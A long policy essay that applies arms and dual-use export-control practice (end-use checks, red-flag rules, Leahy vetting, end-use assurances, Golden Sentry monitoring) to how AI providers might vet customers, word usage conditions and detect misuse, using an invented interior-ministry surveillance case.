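In an older audit, the State Department Office of Inspector General reviewed all 132 checks that the directorate completed after licensing in fiscal 2004. Of these, 19 were unfavourable, and in seven the supposed recipient had not ordered the items, which included spare parts for C-130 cargo aircraft. Asking the recipients about the orders revealed the problem, which merely confirming that they existed would not have done. An AI provider can be deceived in the same way when someone applies in the name of a real hospital or laboratory.

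### What exporters have to find out for themselves

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses goods that have both civilian and military uses, and it rarely visits buyers before licensing a sale. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, the bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025. Only 54 of the 1,840 end-use checks it completed in fiscal 2025 took place before licensing, or roughly one for every 565 applications. Many sales need no licence application unless the seller knows something troubling about the customer, so the system depends heavily on what sellers know and what they do about it.

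In these rules, "knowledge" includes awareness of a "high probability" that a buyer will put goods to a forbidden use, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An exporter that deliberately avoids learning the facts also counts as knowing them. This broad definition matters most for the "catch-all" rules, which forbid exporting any item, however ordinary, without a licence if the exporter knows it will help someone make or use missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. CSET says these rules can also apply to AI models.

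The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* tells exporters under this standard to look for "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper use, user or destination. Examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer that turns down routine installation, and a customer that becomes evasive when asked whether it will re-export the goods. If there are no red flags, the exporter may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to verify it. An exporter that finds a red flag must inquire and then reconsider the whole sale. If it still has doubts, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to the Bureau.

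The guidance also forbids "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing how they will use the product. A firm can be liable for what a single employee knows, so it needs a way for employees to report suspicions to senior staff who can act on them.

These rules would treat the interior ministry case differently from the theories of complicity. The published report on the tapping of journalists' phones might not have created a duty to inquire, because the duty covers information that comes to the firm, and nobody at the provider had read the report. But the tenfold rise in audio was in the provider's own billing records and did not fit the ministry's stated need, so the provider should have asked about it in April or May, before the newspaper wrote in July.

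The Bureau of Industry and Security now expects sellers of the advanced chips used to train AI models to vet customers even when nothing looks suspicious. *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists steps to take with every new customer, especially those outside a group of trusted countries. Sellers should look up when the company was incorporated, since a firm founded after the October 2022 chip controls may exist to evade them. They should find out where its ultimate parent has its headquarters and consider whether its line of business fits the order. They should also get a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what.

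A data centre should state in writing that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers. The Bureau recommends that sellers confirm this with a site visit or an independent auditor. Some other statements are much harder to confirm. For example, a cloud company should attest that it is not giving Chinese-headquartered customers access to the chips for training AI models, but inspecting the building won't show the seller who will rent the machines next year. Asking for the statement still has some value because the Bureau treats unwillingness to sign as a possible red flag.

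Ownership rules have been less stable. In September 2025, the Bureau added a red flag for exporters that know a foreign party has a blacklisted owner. It requires them to determine the size of the owner's stake or, if they cannot, to get a licence where the rules require one. In November 2025, the Bureau suspended this requirement until 9 November 2026. Under another red flag, cloud companies are to ask certain foreign customers whether they intend to export the models they train. This flag relies on a control on model weights from the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau has said it will not enforce and plans to rescind.

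### Vetting military units by their record

Blue Lantern and the red-flag rules are mainly used to check whether a buyer is genuine, while the Leahy laws apply even when the buyer's identity is not in doubt. According to Human Rights First's *Transparency in the Leahy Laws*, these two provisions require the State and Defense Departments to withhold assistance from any foreign security unit credibly implicated in a gross violation of human rights, such as torture or extrajudicial killing. A country can still receive aid while one of its battalions is barred.

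According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights*, the Secretary of Defense can waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances". The Secretary can also lift it if the foreign government has taken all necessary corrective steps, or if the help is needed for disaster relief or another emergency. For each of these decisions, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of State and report to Congress within 15 days.

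Very few foreign units fail the vetting. Nepyork's *U.S. Reports Low Rejection Rate in FY 2024 Security Aid Vetting* cites State Department figures showing 96 rejections for gross violations among more than 227,000 cases in fiscal 2024, or about one in 2,400. Most units may have clean records, or the vetters may have very little information about them.

The US embassy in Egypt recorded little information for vetting recipients of military aid. The Intercept's *State Department Fails to Vet or Monitor Military Aid to Egypt* (2016) reports findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for 2011 to 2015. State Department rules required embassies to upload information on gross human rights violations to a computer system for later vetting, but staff had uploaded only three reports since 2011, none of them after the 2013 military coup. The embassy vetted more than 5,500 Egyptian individuals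 and units and rejected 18, none of them after the coup. GAO also found that the United States had trained some recipients before completing the required vetting.

Vetting can also fail when staff have more information than they can process. Hudson's *Classified US Report Finds Backlog of Hundreds of Possible Israeli Human Rights* describes a report by the State Department's inspector general on Israeli units in Gaza. Officials told Hudson that the report found "many hundreds" of potential violations, which the department would need several years to review. A ban that depends on a review has little effect until the review begins.

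An AI provider that sells to governments has good reason to vet the specific unit that will use the model, as well as the ministry it belongs to. For example, approving an entire interior ministry would let both its emergency desk and its intelligence unit use the model. If the provider instead approved only the emergency desk and gave it a separate account, the intelligence unit would at least have to apply under its own name or lie to get access.

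### What an AI provider can verify

AI providers have no embassy staff to visit customers, and arranging a visit themselves would cost far more than most accounts are worth, so they have to rely mainly on documents, public registers and statements from third parties. The table shows how much these sources could establish about an applicant for hosted access.

| What the applicant asserts | Evidence the provider can ask for | Who can confirm it | What the provider still has to take on trust |
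|---|---|---|---|
| Its representative's identity | Identity document and live photograph | An identity-checking firm | That the person is not acting for someone else |
| That it is a real organisation | Registration papers, and a call to a number the provider found independently | The company register and the organisation itself | That it does the business it describes |
| That nobody in a barred country controls it | Ownership records and the parent's address | Registers that record owners, or an auditor | That the named owners are the real ones |
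| That it tests computer security with permission | Written authorisation from the system's owner | The owner | That the testing will stay within the permission |
| That it does legitimate biological research | Proof of employment and of approval for the project | The research institution | That the user will keep to the approved work |
| That it will use the model for a particular purpose | Its line of business, its record and the volume it expects to need | Partly, journalists and human rights groups | What it will actually do |

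The evidence gets weaker towards the end of the table. A provider can check a company register to confirm that a firm exists, but nobody can certify what the firm will do in the future. For an ordinary account, the customer will usually state a purpose without any supporting evidence. The statement is still useful because the provider can compare it with later use, and can more easily justify closing the account if it was false.

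Checking an applicant's location is much less effective than checking its ownership, because a company operating from a permitted country can be wholly owned by a parent in a barred one. This is why the chip guidance includes a check on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. Individuals are much harder to check, since they have no parent company to look up and may be working for a state without saying so. Sign-up did not keep out the Chinese-linked users whose accounts OpenAI later banned.

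Cyber and biological work need a separate level of access. A request to find a flaw in a server could come from its owner's security team or from an attacker, and refusing everyone would deprive defenders of a useful tool. A provider can keep the most dangerous capabilities out of ordinary accounts and open them to applicants who supply the extra evidence in the table. This evidence is stronger when it comes from a third party that a false claim would harm. The owner of a computer system has good reason to speak up if it never authorised a test, whereas any applicant can claim to be a security researcher. Independent researchers and small laboratories will find it hardest to get such confirmation, even when their work is legitimate.

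Who does the vetting also matters. The Commerce Department has used US trade-promotion staff for some of its checks on firearms exports. GAO noted that these officials may introduce a US business to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor, which could put the sale at risk. GAO found that the department had no guidance on separating these duties. An AI company has the same conflict if the salesperson who earns commission on a contract also decides whether the customer's answers are good enough. Where a cloud partner holds the account, the partner also has an interest in the sale, and the model's developer may never see the vetting evidence.

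### How many mistakes a good check makes

Even an accurate check will flag many honest people if few applicants intend misuse. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants intend misuse, and the check catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag 80 wrongdoers and 198 honest people.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intend misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
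| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Suppose a check flags 80 of 100 wrongdoers, along with 198 honest applicants. Only about 29% of those flagged intended any harm. If there were 10 wrongdoers instead of 100, the same check would flag 8 of them and about 200 honest applicants, so only about 4% of the flags would be right. A provider therefore needs some idea of how common wrongdoers are to judge how much to trust a flag.

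Checks aimed at suspicious cases, like Blue Lantern's, do not provide that number. A provider could estimate it roughly by also investigating a random sample of applicants in depth. If it investigated 400 and found 4 wrongdoers, its best estimate would be 1%, though the true figure could easily be between about 0.3% and 2.5%. The estimate would also miss any wrongdoers skilled enough to avoid detection.

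The 80 who were stopped may try again. If each new attempt had the same 20% chance of success, independently of the last, about 49 of the original 100 would have access after three tries. To prevent this, a provider needs something like the State Department's watch list, along with proof of identity so that rejected applicants can't return under new names. However, an honest applicant listed by mistake will be flagged every time, and by every provider that shares the list.

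A provider that wrongly flags an honest applicant subjects them to delay, lost work and the burden of proving their innocence. If it misses a wrongdoer, the people harmed are mostly outsiders who had no part in the transaction, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers are attacked. The provider loses fees when it turns away an honest customer but may lose nothing when it admits a dishonest one, so without outside pressure it has a reason to make the check too lenient. If the law made it pay for every harm but gave rejected applicants no remedy, it would have the opposite incentive and might refuse anyone whose papers were hard to verify, including new companies and people from countries with poor public records.

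How strict the check should be depends on what the account can do. Suppose a stricter version catches 90 of the 100 wrongdoers but flags 5% of honest applicants, or 495 people. It stops 10 more wrongdoers and flags 297 more honest applicants, about 30 for each extra wrongdoer. That is too many if the account is for translating holiday bookings, but acceptable if it gives access to detailed help with dangerous pathogens, where a single success could do far more harm than delaying 30 research projects.

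A wrong flag also does less damage if the applicant can get it corrected. Suppose staff review all 278 flagged cases, clear 90% of the honest applicants and mistakenly clear 10% of the wrongdoers. About 20 honest applicants would still be refused instead of 198, and 28 wrongdoers would get through instead of 20. The provider should pay for this review, because it chose the check and earns the fees. It can reasonably ask applicants for evidence that only they have. While applicants wait, the provider can give them an ordinary account without the restricted capabilities, so that an error does them less harm.

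Applicants who are wrongly refused can ask for a review, but people harmed by a wrongly approved customer have no comparable way to correct the mistake. For the most dangerous capabilities, it is therefore fairer to delay honest applicants than to expose other people to the risk of misuse, as long as someone reviews refusals promptly and gives reasons.

### Genuine customers who change their purpose

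Vetting is meant to catch applicants who lie, but it cannot detect plans they make later. In the ministry case, officials may have been sincere in January when they said the model was for emergency calls. Their identity, legal status and even intentions could have passed inspection, and the surveillance would still have started in April. Some approved customers will also resell their access, which an identity check does not prevent.

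Customers who turn to misuse after approval could easily outnumber the wrongdoers whom the check missed. If 1% of the 9,702 honest applicants who passed turned to misuse over the following year, there would be 97 new wrongdoers, nearly five times the 20 who passed at the start. A better entrance check would not catch them. Leahy vetting has the same limit, because a unit with a clean record can commit its first violation with the equipment it has just received.

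Arms licensing partly addresses the problem by making approval temporary. The Congressional Research Service notes that an American export licence lasts four years, or until the exporter has delivered the authorised value or quantity. In fiscal 2019 the State Department also began checking certain foreign defence companies when another foreign firm acquires them, since a new owner may not keep the previous owner's promises. GAO reports that the department had made about 50 of these checks.

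An AI provider could copy both ideas by approving a customer for a stated use, period and volume, and vetting it again if it changed owners, asked for restricted capabilities or exceeded the approved volume. With a volume cap, the ministry's tenfold increase would have prompted a new application within weeks. But the ministry could have answered that emergency calls had gone up, and its identity and ownership papers would have looked the same as in January. To check that explanation, the provider would have needed evidence of how the ministry was using the model.

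## Writing the conditions of use

After vetting a customer, the provider agrees with it on conditions for what the customer may do. The wording of these conditions also determines what the provider can later call a breach. If the conditions are vague, the provider may know exactly what the customer did and still be unable to show that the customer breached them.

### The clauses of an end-use assurance

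A full end-use assurance in the arms trade names the user, limits the purpose, forbids passing the item on, lets the supplier inspect it and sets the consequence of a breach. States often leave some of these out. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, published a list called *End-User Assurances Commonly Used* (2022), which covers software and technology as well as weapons. The list is not binding, and it divides its entries into essential and optional ones.

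Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones, examined 75 end-use documents from 15 countries in 2019. Domit and colleagues report that only 35 clearly named the exporting company and that fewer than half had a clear contract or order number. All 75 were linked to diverted arms or ammunition, so the sample cannot show how common these gaps are in transfers without diversion.

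Some of the documents identified the end user only as "government", which could mean the army, the police or a ministry. Even when the supplier knows which unit received the goods, moving them to another unit may not break the agreement. GAO describes a case from January 2023 in which a foreign partner moved American-supplied military vehicles between units of its own government. The State Department reviewed the agreements and decided this was not a violation, though it still wanted the partner to address it. More than two years later, the two sides had not resolved the matter.

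The purpose clause usually forbids any use other than the declared one, so it is only as precise as the declaration. A promise to use weapons for "national military purposes" allows nearly everything an army does. Project Ploughshares gives the example of sending arms bought for domestic security to a foreign war, which would break a narrower promise.

A re-export clause may ban re-export, require prior written permission, or allow only the re-exports that the exporting state has already permitted in the document. Almost all of the 75 documents had such a clause, but there were 19 different wordings.

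The wording of the conditions mattered after Switzerland exported more than 225,000 grenades to a Middle Eastern country in 2003. The buyer had signed a promise not to re-export them, but the next year it donated some to another country in the region, which lost them. The Swiss form had not defined "re-export" or distinguished it from a gift or loan. Swiss officials still treated the donation as a diversion, and in 2012 they reworded the form to cover transfers without payment. For riskier destinations, they also began to require the buyer's consent to on-site checks.

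A right to inspect achieves little if the supplier does not use it. Sweden sometimes included this right in its end-user certificates, but Bromley found in *End-Use Controls* (2015) that Sweden never carried out inspections systematically, largely because it lacked the capacity and resources. By the time he wrote, Sweden appeared to have dropped the clause.

If an assurance does not set the consequence of a breach, the supplier decides it after the breach and may treat customers differently. In 2009, Swedish anti-tank missiles sold to Venezuela were found with FARC rebels in Colombia. Sweden suspended arms exports to Venezuela and was dissatisfied with its answers. In 2012, Swedish recoilless rifles sold to India were found with Myanmar's army, which was under an EU arms embargo. India answered Sweden's questions, and Bromley found no sign that the incident affected licences for exports to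 India. He suggests that India's greater importance as a customer may explain the difference, but notes that India also cooperated more and that its rifles had gone to another state rather than a rebel group.

### Two cases that turned on the wording

In the aircraft case mentioned earlier, State Department officials found no violation because the sale agreement had not clearly limited the aircraft's use. According to GAO, they then sent the US embassy a cable telling it to clarify the requirements.

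The finding therefore shows that the contract did not clearly forbid the use, but not whether the use was harmful. The officials also had to seek clearer terms when the partner already had the aircraft and so had less reason to accept them. US law provides default purposes where an agreement sets none, but these include internal security and legitimate self-defence, which a government could claim for many kinds of military flight.

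The second case concerns Heckler & Koch, a German arms maker that began supplying rifles and submachine guns for Mexican police forces in 2005. It sold them to a branch of Mexico's defence ministry, which resold them to the country's states. The German Foreign Office was worried about police abuses in some of those states. The Deutscher Bundestag's parliamentary question *G36-Sturmgewehr-Exporte von Heckler und Koch nach Mexiko* names them as Chiapas, Chihuahua, Jalisco and Guerrero. To address these concerns, the Mexican authorities issued end-use declarations listing the states that would receive the weapons.

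Germany's Federal Court of Justice found in BGH (2021) that the lists were false. People working for the company had prompted the Mexican authorities to leave out the states that worried the Foreign Office, regardless of where the weapons were really going. Between May 2006 and June 2009, weapons and parts worth €3,730,044 went to states deliberately left off the declarations. The parliamentary question repeats a documentary's allegation that Germany's economics ministry had told the company to expect approval if the four states were removed from the declarations.

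The company needed two licences, one under the War Weapons Control Act and one under the Foreign Trade Act. Prosecutors argued that sending rifles to the omitted states amounted to exporting war weapons without a licence. That argument depended on whether the declarations were part of the licence, and in 2019 the regional court in Stuttgart decided they were not. The declarations were a precondition for the licence, but its text incorporated only the applicant's statement that the weapons would stay in Mexico. The Foreign Trade Act licence likewise named "various police units in Mexico".

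The Federal Court upheld this reading in 2021. It started from the licence's wording, as a recipient would objectively understand it. The company's staff knew that officials cared about the individual states, but that knowledge did not add a restriction to the text. The fraud did not cancel the licence either, because a licence obtained by deception remains valid until the authority withdraws it. The Foreign Trade Act treats exporting on such a licence as exporting without one, but the War Weapons Control Act has no such provision, and the court left any gap for the legislature to fill.

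The Stuttgart court therefore convicted none of the defendants under the War Weapons Control Act, but it convicted two of them under the Foreign Trade Act. A former head of sales received a suspended sentence of 22 months for exports on licences obtained by deception, and a clerk received a suspended sentence of 17 months for helping. DW's *Heckler & Koch to pay for illegal arms sales to Mexico* (2021) reports that the court acquitted three other people. The court also acquitted the former head of sales and the clerk over one contract for 370 rifles, because the export office had granted its Foreign Trade Act licence without seeing the false declaration.

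The company had to give up its revenue from the sales, without deducting the cost of making the weapons, even though its directors had acted in good faith. A further ruling in March 2024 settled the last part of the €3.7 million (Himmelheber, *Mexiko-Verfahren*, 2024).

According to the campaign group Öku-Büro's *Bankrotterklärung für die deutsche Rüstungsexportkontrolle*, the German government had previously argued that end-use declarations were part of the licence. An AI provider could make the same mistake by assuming that a customer who wrote "emergency calls" on its application is bound to that purpose, even though the contract allows any lawful use. To avoid this, the contract can limit the customer to the purpose given in its application.

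### What AI usage policies forbid and allow

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Both policies include precise bans and very broad ones.

Anthropic forbids tracking people without their consent through their location, communications or associations, and specifically mentions facial recognition and predictive policing. The ban also covers analyzing data collected earlier, so the interior ministry in the invented case could not defend itself by saying it had already recorded the calls. But the same section bans police uses that would violate or impair anyone's "liberty, civil liberties, or human rights". Every arrest impairs someone's liberty, so a literal reading would rule out help with ordinary police work. On any narrower reading, customers have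 to guess which police uses Anthropic would allow.

OpenAI bans "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces", which is precise enough for an engineer to follow. It also forbids monitoring or profiling people's private information without their authorisation. Customers must get OpenAI's approval before using its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence work. The interior ministry would probably have needed approval to transcribe tapped calls, even if its own law allowed the tapping. Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians, as the Azure dispute showed, but a provider enforcing such a ban has to decide how many people must be watched before the surveillance counts as "mass".

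Both Anthropic and OpenAI make exceptions. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, and each applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions. Such an exception is close to a good end-use assurance because it names both the user and the purpose. But the terms may be in a separate contract, so the published policy does not show what a particular government may do. For example, OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War allows "all lawful purposes" within certain limits, according to contract language the company published.

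OpenAI used to require developers to register their applications, but it dropped this requirement in November 2022 and said it would monitor for violations instead. The change made it easier to start using the models, but OpenAI may now have no stated purpose to compare with an ordinary customer's later use.

### Flow-down, audit and sanctions

Many people use a model through another company's product, and a flow-down clause is meant to extend the provider's conditions to them. Anthropic applies its policy directly to cloud customers, resellers' customers and the users of products built on its models. OpenAI's *Business terms* put the duty on the business customer, which must not "permit End Users" to break the law or OpenAI's policies. OpenAI can then hold that customer responsible, though it is unclear whether a customer "permits" misuse that it failed to notice. A stronger clause would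 require the customer to put the same conditions in its own contracts, keep records, report suspected breaches and cut off offenders. Liability law determines whether such terms bind the users themselves or affect a victim's claim.

OpenAI also requires prior approval for any service that lets third parties use its models directly. This resembles the arms clause requiring written permission for re-export. Companies that only build a model into their own product do not need this approval. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale and giving access to anyone it has banned.

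Both companies rely on monitoring their own services for enforcement. OpenAI's usage policy gives it no right to inspect a customer's records or premises. Monitoring may be enough for many hosted accounts, but a provider whose model runs inside a customer's closed network needs a contractual right to see the logs.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's general policy sets a sanction for each kind of breach. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow or limit its access, suspend it or close the account on suspicion alone. OpenAI may withdraw access or impose other penalties, and customers can appeal. This flexibility lets a provider act quickly and fit its response to the facts, but it also makes it easier to treat a large customer more gently than a small one, as Sweden may have done with India.

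### Which breaches a provider could detect

BSA, a software industry group, argues in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* that a company's responsibilities should depend on its role. It says that developers "generally lack information about how other companies deploy their AI tools". This is true of what happens after a model's answer leaves the service, but less true of the requests when the developer hosts the model, as the table shows.

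| Condition | What a host could see, if its privacy commitments allow | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| No access for banned users | Linked accounts, payment details and sign-in patterns | Proof of who is behind the account |
| No training of rival models on outputs | Large volumes of systematic requests | Evidence of what the customer did with the answers |
| No tracking of people without consent | Names, locations or recordings in the requests | Whether those people consented |
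| Use only for the approved purpose | The content and volume of requests | Customer records that confirm or contradict the stated purpose |
| Review of high-risk advice by a qualified person | Almost nothing, since the review happens afterwards | The customer's records of its reviews |
| No harm to human rights through police use | Perhaps a request that suggests a target | What the police did next |

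Anthropic requires the review in the fifth row for uses such as medical and legal advice. The condition is sensible, and the customer is the right party to carry it out. But unless the contract also requires the customer to keep records and show them on request, the provider will probably learn of a breach only from a complaint.

For open weights, the middle column would be empty. A licence can list the same forbidden purposes and require anyone who shares the weights to include the terms. But the publisher has to wait for someone else to discover a breach, and the weights will still work even if it terminates the licence.

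### Redrafting a vague ban

If the interior ministry's contract had banned only "unlawful surveillance", the ministry could have answered the newspaper's July evidence with a warrant signed by its own minister. To prove a breach, the provider would have had to show that the surveillance broke that country's interception law, which might well allow the tapping of journalists. The original example's ban on surveilling journalists is better, but the provider would still have to find out who was speaking in each recording.

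It is easier to check where a recording came from. A redraft could use that as its test, with numbers chosen here for illustration:

1. User. Only the ministry's emergency call centre may use the service, through accounts in the names of individual staff. The centre may share a transcript with the crews and officers answering that call, but may not sell, lend or give access or transcripts to anyone else.
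2. Permitted activity. The centre may transcribe and translate calls that people make to the emergency number, in order to answer them.
3. Forbidden activity. The ministry may not submit a recording of any other conversation, even if a law, court or minister has authorised the recording. It may not get another body to do so on its behalf.
4. Evidence of breach. Each request must carry the call's reference number. If the phone operator has no record of a matching emergency call, the request counts as a breach unless the ministry shows within five working days that a technical fault was to blame. A monthly volume more than 25% above the approved figure, or a credible outside report, leads to a check but does not prove a breach.
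5. Checks. An independent auditor, chosen and paid by the provider, may compare 200 randomly selected requests each quarter with the operator's records, and may do so again whenever clause 4 calls for a check. The auditor sees reference numbers, times and call lengths but does not listen to the calls.
6. Consequence. If the ministry refuses a check or the auditor confirms a breach, the provider closes all staff accounts within 24 hours. For 30 days it continues to accept calls sent automatically from the emergency exchange, so that callers do not lose the service while the ministry finds a replacement. The ministry may appeal to an arbitrator named in the contract, but the accounts stay closed during the appeal.

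Under this contract, the growth in the ministry's audio would have triggered a check within weeks. Once the volume had grown tenfold, about nine in ten recordings would have had no matching emergency call, so the auditor would have found the breach almost immediately. The provider could have closed the accounts long before the August beating, and perhaps before the one in May, without having to show that the tapping was illegal or that the people on the calls were journalists.

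Smaller-scale surveillance would be harder to find. If one request in 50 were a tapped call, a sample of 200 requests would have a 98% chance of including at least one. If one in 500 were, the chance would be 33% in any one quarter and about 80% over four quarters. The check also depends on honest records from the phone operator, and the same government may control that operator.

### Whether precise rules invite evasion

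Under a vague ban, a customer can never be sure that a loophole is safe, but a customer that knows exactly what a contract forbids can look for a way around it. The ministry could keep its extra volume below 25%. It could also play its tapped recordings down the emergency line, so that each received a genuine reference number. The Heckler & Koch case partly supports this objection, because the BGH accepted that the company's staff had understood the scope of the licences and exploited flaws in the wording of the declarations.

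But vague wording also helps the customer when the supplier has to prove a breach, as the aircraft case shows. The convictions in the Heckler & Koch case were possible because the end-use declarations were precise, even though the permission was vague. Such declarations usually named only a country. If the ones in this case had named only Mexico, they would have been true, and the prosecutors would have had no false statement about the destination.

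The provider can deal with many evasions by adding a general clause to the precise ones. In this contract, it could forbid the ministry from using the service, by any route, to monitor what identifiable people say to each other. Playing tapped calls down the emergency line would then be a breach, whatever reference numbers they carried. OpenAI similarly bans customers from supplying training material for rival models, even if they do so through someone else or never train the model themselves.

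A breach of a general clause is harder to prove, so it should have a different consequence. A breach of the precise clause can lead to automatic closure of the account, while a suspected breach of the general one should first lead to an inquiry, with restrictions if the evidence is serious. The ministry would then know which conduct would certainly end its access to the service, but could not assume that everything else was allowed.

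More detail does not always make a rule clearer. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* explains that the company rewrote its policy on law enforcement because several exceptions for back-office and analytical tools sometimes made it hard to tell which uses were permitted. Detailed conditions are also expensive to negotiate and check. A provider cannot draw up a separate contract for everyone who signs up for a chatbot, so it must rely on general rules for most accounts and save detailed conditions for customers whose misuse could do serious harm.

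## Checking use after delivery

Even when a condition is precise, someone has to check whether the customer is complying with it. The Pentagon has run a programme to check on the arms it supplies since the 1990s, and auditors have found that its inspectors can usually tell whether a buyer still has a weapon but not how the buyer used it. A provider of a hosted AI model has nearly the opposite problem, because it can record every request but often cannot tell what the customer wanted the answer for.

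### How Golden Sentry works

In 1996 Congress required a programme to monitor American arms supplied to other countries. "To the extent practicable", it had to give reasonable assurance that recipients were using the arms for the purposes for which they received them. The Pentagon set up Golden Sentry for the equipment it transfers itself, while the State Department's Blue Lantern covers commercial sales. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022), an audit of equipment sent to El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, describes how the programme works:

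1. Listing. Pentagon staff at the US embassy enter the most sensitive items in a central database by serial number. In peacetime they had 90 days from delivery to make this first count.
2. Routine check. At least once a quarter, the staff observe any one item, or group of items, somewhere in the country. They can do this while visiting a base on other business.
3. Enhanced check. Once a year, they inspect the places where the recipient stores the sensitive items and count every item by serial number. GAO's *Excess Defense Articles* (2025) reports that 19 types of item required this, including certain missiles and night-vision devices.
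4. Report. The staff record each check and report any suspected violation to the State Department, the regional military command and the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which runs the programme.

The routine check requires very little. One embassy completed its check by looking at a social media post of an American-supplied plane being loaded with Covid-19 vaccines, and another by watching five helicopters fly over an Independence Day celebration. Even so, staff in Guatemala and Honduras each completed all four quarterly checks in only one of the five years that GAO examined. But in its 2025 audit, GAO found that staff in five other countries, including Israel and Colombia, had generally made the quarterly checks.

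The enhanced check is much more thorough, but it depends on an accurate list of items to count. El Salvador had 303 items that needed a yearly count, but embassy staff counted only 35 because they wrongly believed the other 268 were exempt. Embassy staff in Honduras made the same mistake with 70 night-vision devices. One Pentagon spreadsheet showed those checks as complete, but officials told GAO that it was probably wrong. Nobody was assigned to verify the lists, so for years supervisors judged the embassies' performance against inaccurate lists. By June 2026, according to GAO, the Pentagon had told its regional commands to review the data every quarter.

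### Why inspectors rarely see misuse

The most important finding in the 2022 audit is that, as Pentagon officials told GAO, they had not designed Golden Sentry to verify how recipients use equipment. Its visits check whether the recipient still has the items and protects them properly. In a letter responding to the audit, the Pentagon said that its staff do not watch the equipment in operation and so "are unlikely to observe any misuse". It expected to hear of misuse from third parties.

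More diligent inspectors would not have solved this problem, because a rifle looks the same at the annual count whether soldiers last fired it at drug traffickers or at demonstrators. Visits are better at detecting unauthorised transfers. In one case GAO describes, an official noticed markings on American-supplied vehicles suggesting that the recipient had given them to a unit the US had not approved.

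An inventory can easily miss misuse, as a case in Guatemala shows. Between 2013 and 2018, the United States gave the country 220 Jeeps for anti-drug task forces. On 31 August 2018, President Jimmy Morales announced he would not renew the mandate of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission, which was reportedly investigating his campaign finances. The same day, seven of the Jeeps, with weapons mounted, circled the US embassy and then parked outside the commission's headquarters. An inspector visiting the unit the next morning could have found every Jeep present and in good order.

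Golden Sentry did not cover the Jeeps, because the Pentagon had supplied them under a separate counter-narcotics law, so the incident was not a failure of the programme. But officials told GAO that their response would have been the same if it had. Outside reports were also sometimes inconclusive. In October 2021, photographs appeared to show the Jeeps in a convoy sent to protests against a mining company, but Pentagon officials could not establish where or when the photographs were taken.

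In its letter, the Pentagon defended its approach by arguing that recipients promise in writing to use equipment properly and have a strong interest in keeping that promise because they want more American supplies. It said most problems come from honest misunderstandings about when a recipient needs permission. This explanation is plausible for an ally that forgets to ask before moving vehicles to another base, but less convincing for Guatemala, where the Pentagon itself concluded that the government had repeatedly misused the Jeeps.

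A supplier that depends on outsiders to detect misuse also has to read what they publish. GAO asked about a 2018 newspaper report that Honduran military police had killed and injured civilians with American-made rifles, and found that neither department had investigated it. State Department officials had not considered searching their own annual human rights reports for signs that recipients were misusing American equipment.

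After the first Jeep incident, a member of Congress asked what monitoring would identify misuse. Both departments pointed to Golden Sentry, which gave Congress reason to think that someone was checking. GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether the programme gave reasonable assurance about use, and the Pentagon agreed. Three years later, in December 2025, officials told GAO they were working with the State Department to set up a study.

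### Counting weapons during a war

Even taking inventory is difficult during a war. GAO's *Ukraine* (2024) draws on delivery data from August 2021 to October 2023 and interviews with officials in the United States, Germany and Poland. Most American staff left Ukraine shortly before the Russian invasion in February 2022. When the embassy reopened that August, it had fewer staff, and security rules barred them from most areas outside Kyiv. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG, 2024) reported that by June 2023, inventories were overdue for sensitive items worth $1.005 billion, or 59% of the total value.

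In December 2022, the Pentagon changed its rules for checking weapons in hostile environments. Staff could make the first count before shipment, when conditions allowed, and no longer had to count every item each year. Trained Ukrainian officers could do their own reporting on the weapons by video call, email or text message, and the Pentagon gave them barcode scanners to read the serial numbers.

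These changes seem to have helped. DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that the share of overdue items had fallen from 60% in June 2023 to 12% in May 2024, even though the total value of sensitive items had risen to $2.61 billion. It credited Ukrainian self-reporting and better inventory procedures at the American office. Weapons that arrived through other countries were harder to track, and 30% of them had no inventory data in the Pentagon's database.

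The improvement applied only to sensitive items. GAO found that 91% of the items approved for Ukraine from American stocks needed only routine monitoring, and that the Pentagon had no established system for recording whether Ukraine had lost or destroyed them. The Pentagon also had not formally evaluated whether its wartime rules still ensured that Ukraine used the weapons for their intended purposes. In March 2026, officials told GAO that they would take steps to do so.

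DoD OIG's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) examined the same kind of monitoring. Dayton Daily News reports that only 44% of the sensitive items available for inspection had an up-to-date check in November 2024, and the rest were more than 30 days overdue. The up-to-date share had been 69% before the war in Gaza, so the embassy's staff were already behind on nearly a third of the items when the war began.

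Staff shortages, travel restrictions and the fighting all contributed to the decline. The American office was supposed to record the status of weapons that Israel had deployed or fired, and to obtain documents explaining why nobody could inspect them, but it did not do so accurately. Between October 2023 and April 2024, officials could not track 42 deliveries of more than four million munitions because Israel had already deployed much of the equipment (Noury, 2025). Neither of the two bodies that supervised the office had inspected it, though an inspection might have revealed the problem.

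The inspector general cautioned that incomplete monitoring does not mean Israel misused the weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post. Even a complete inventory would not have shown that Israel used them properly.

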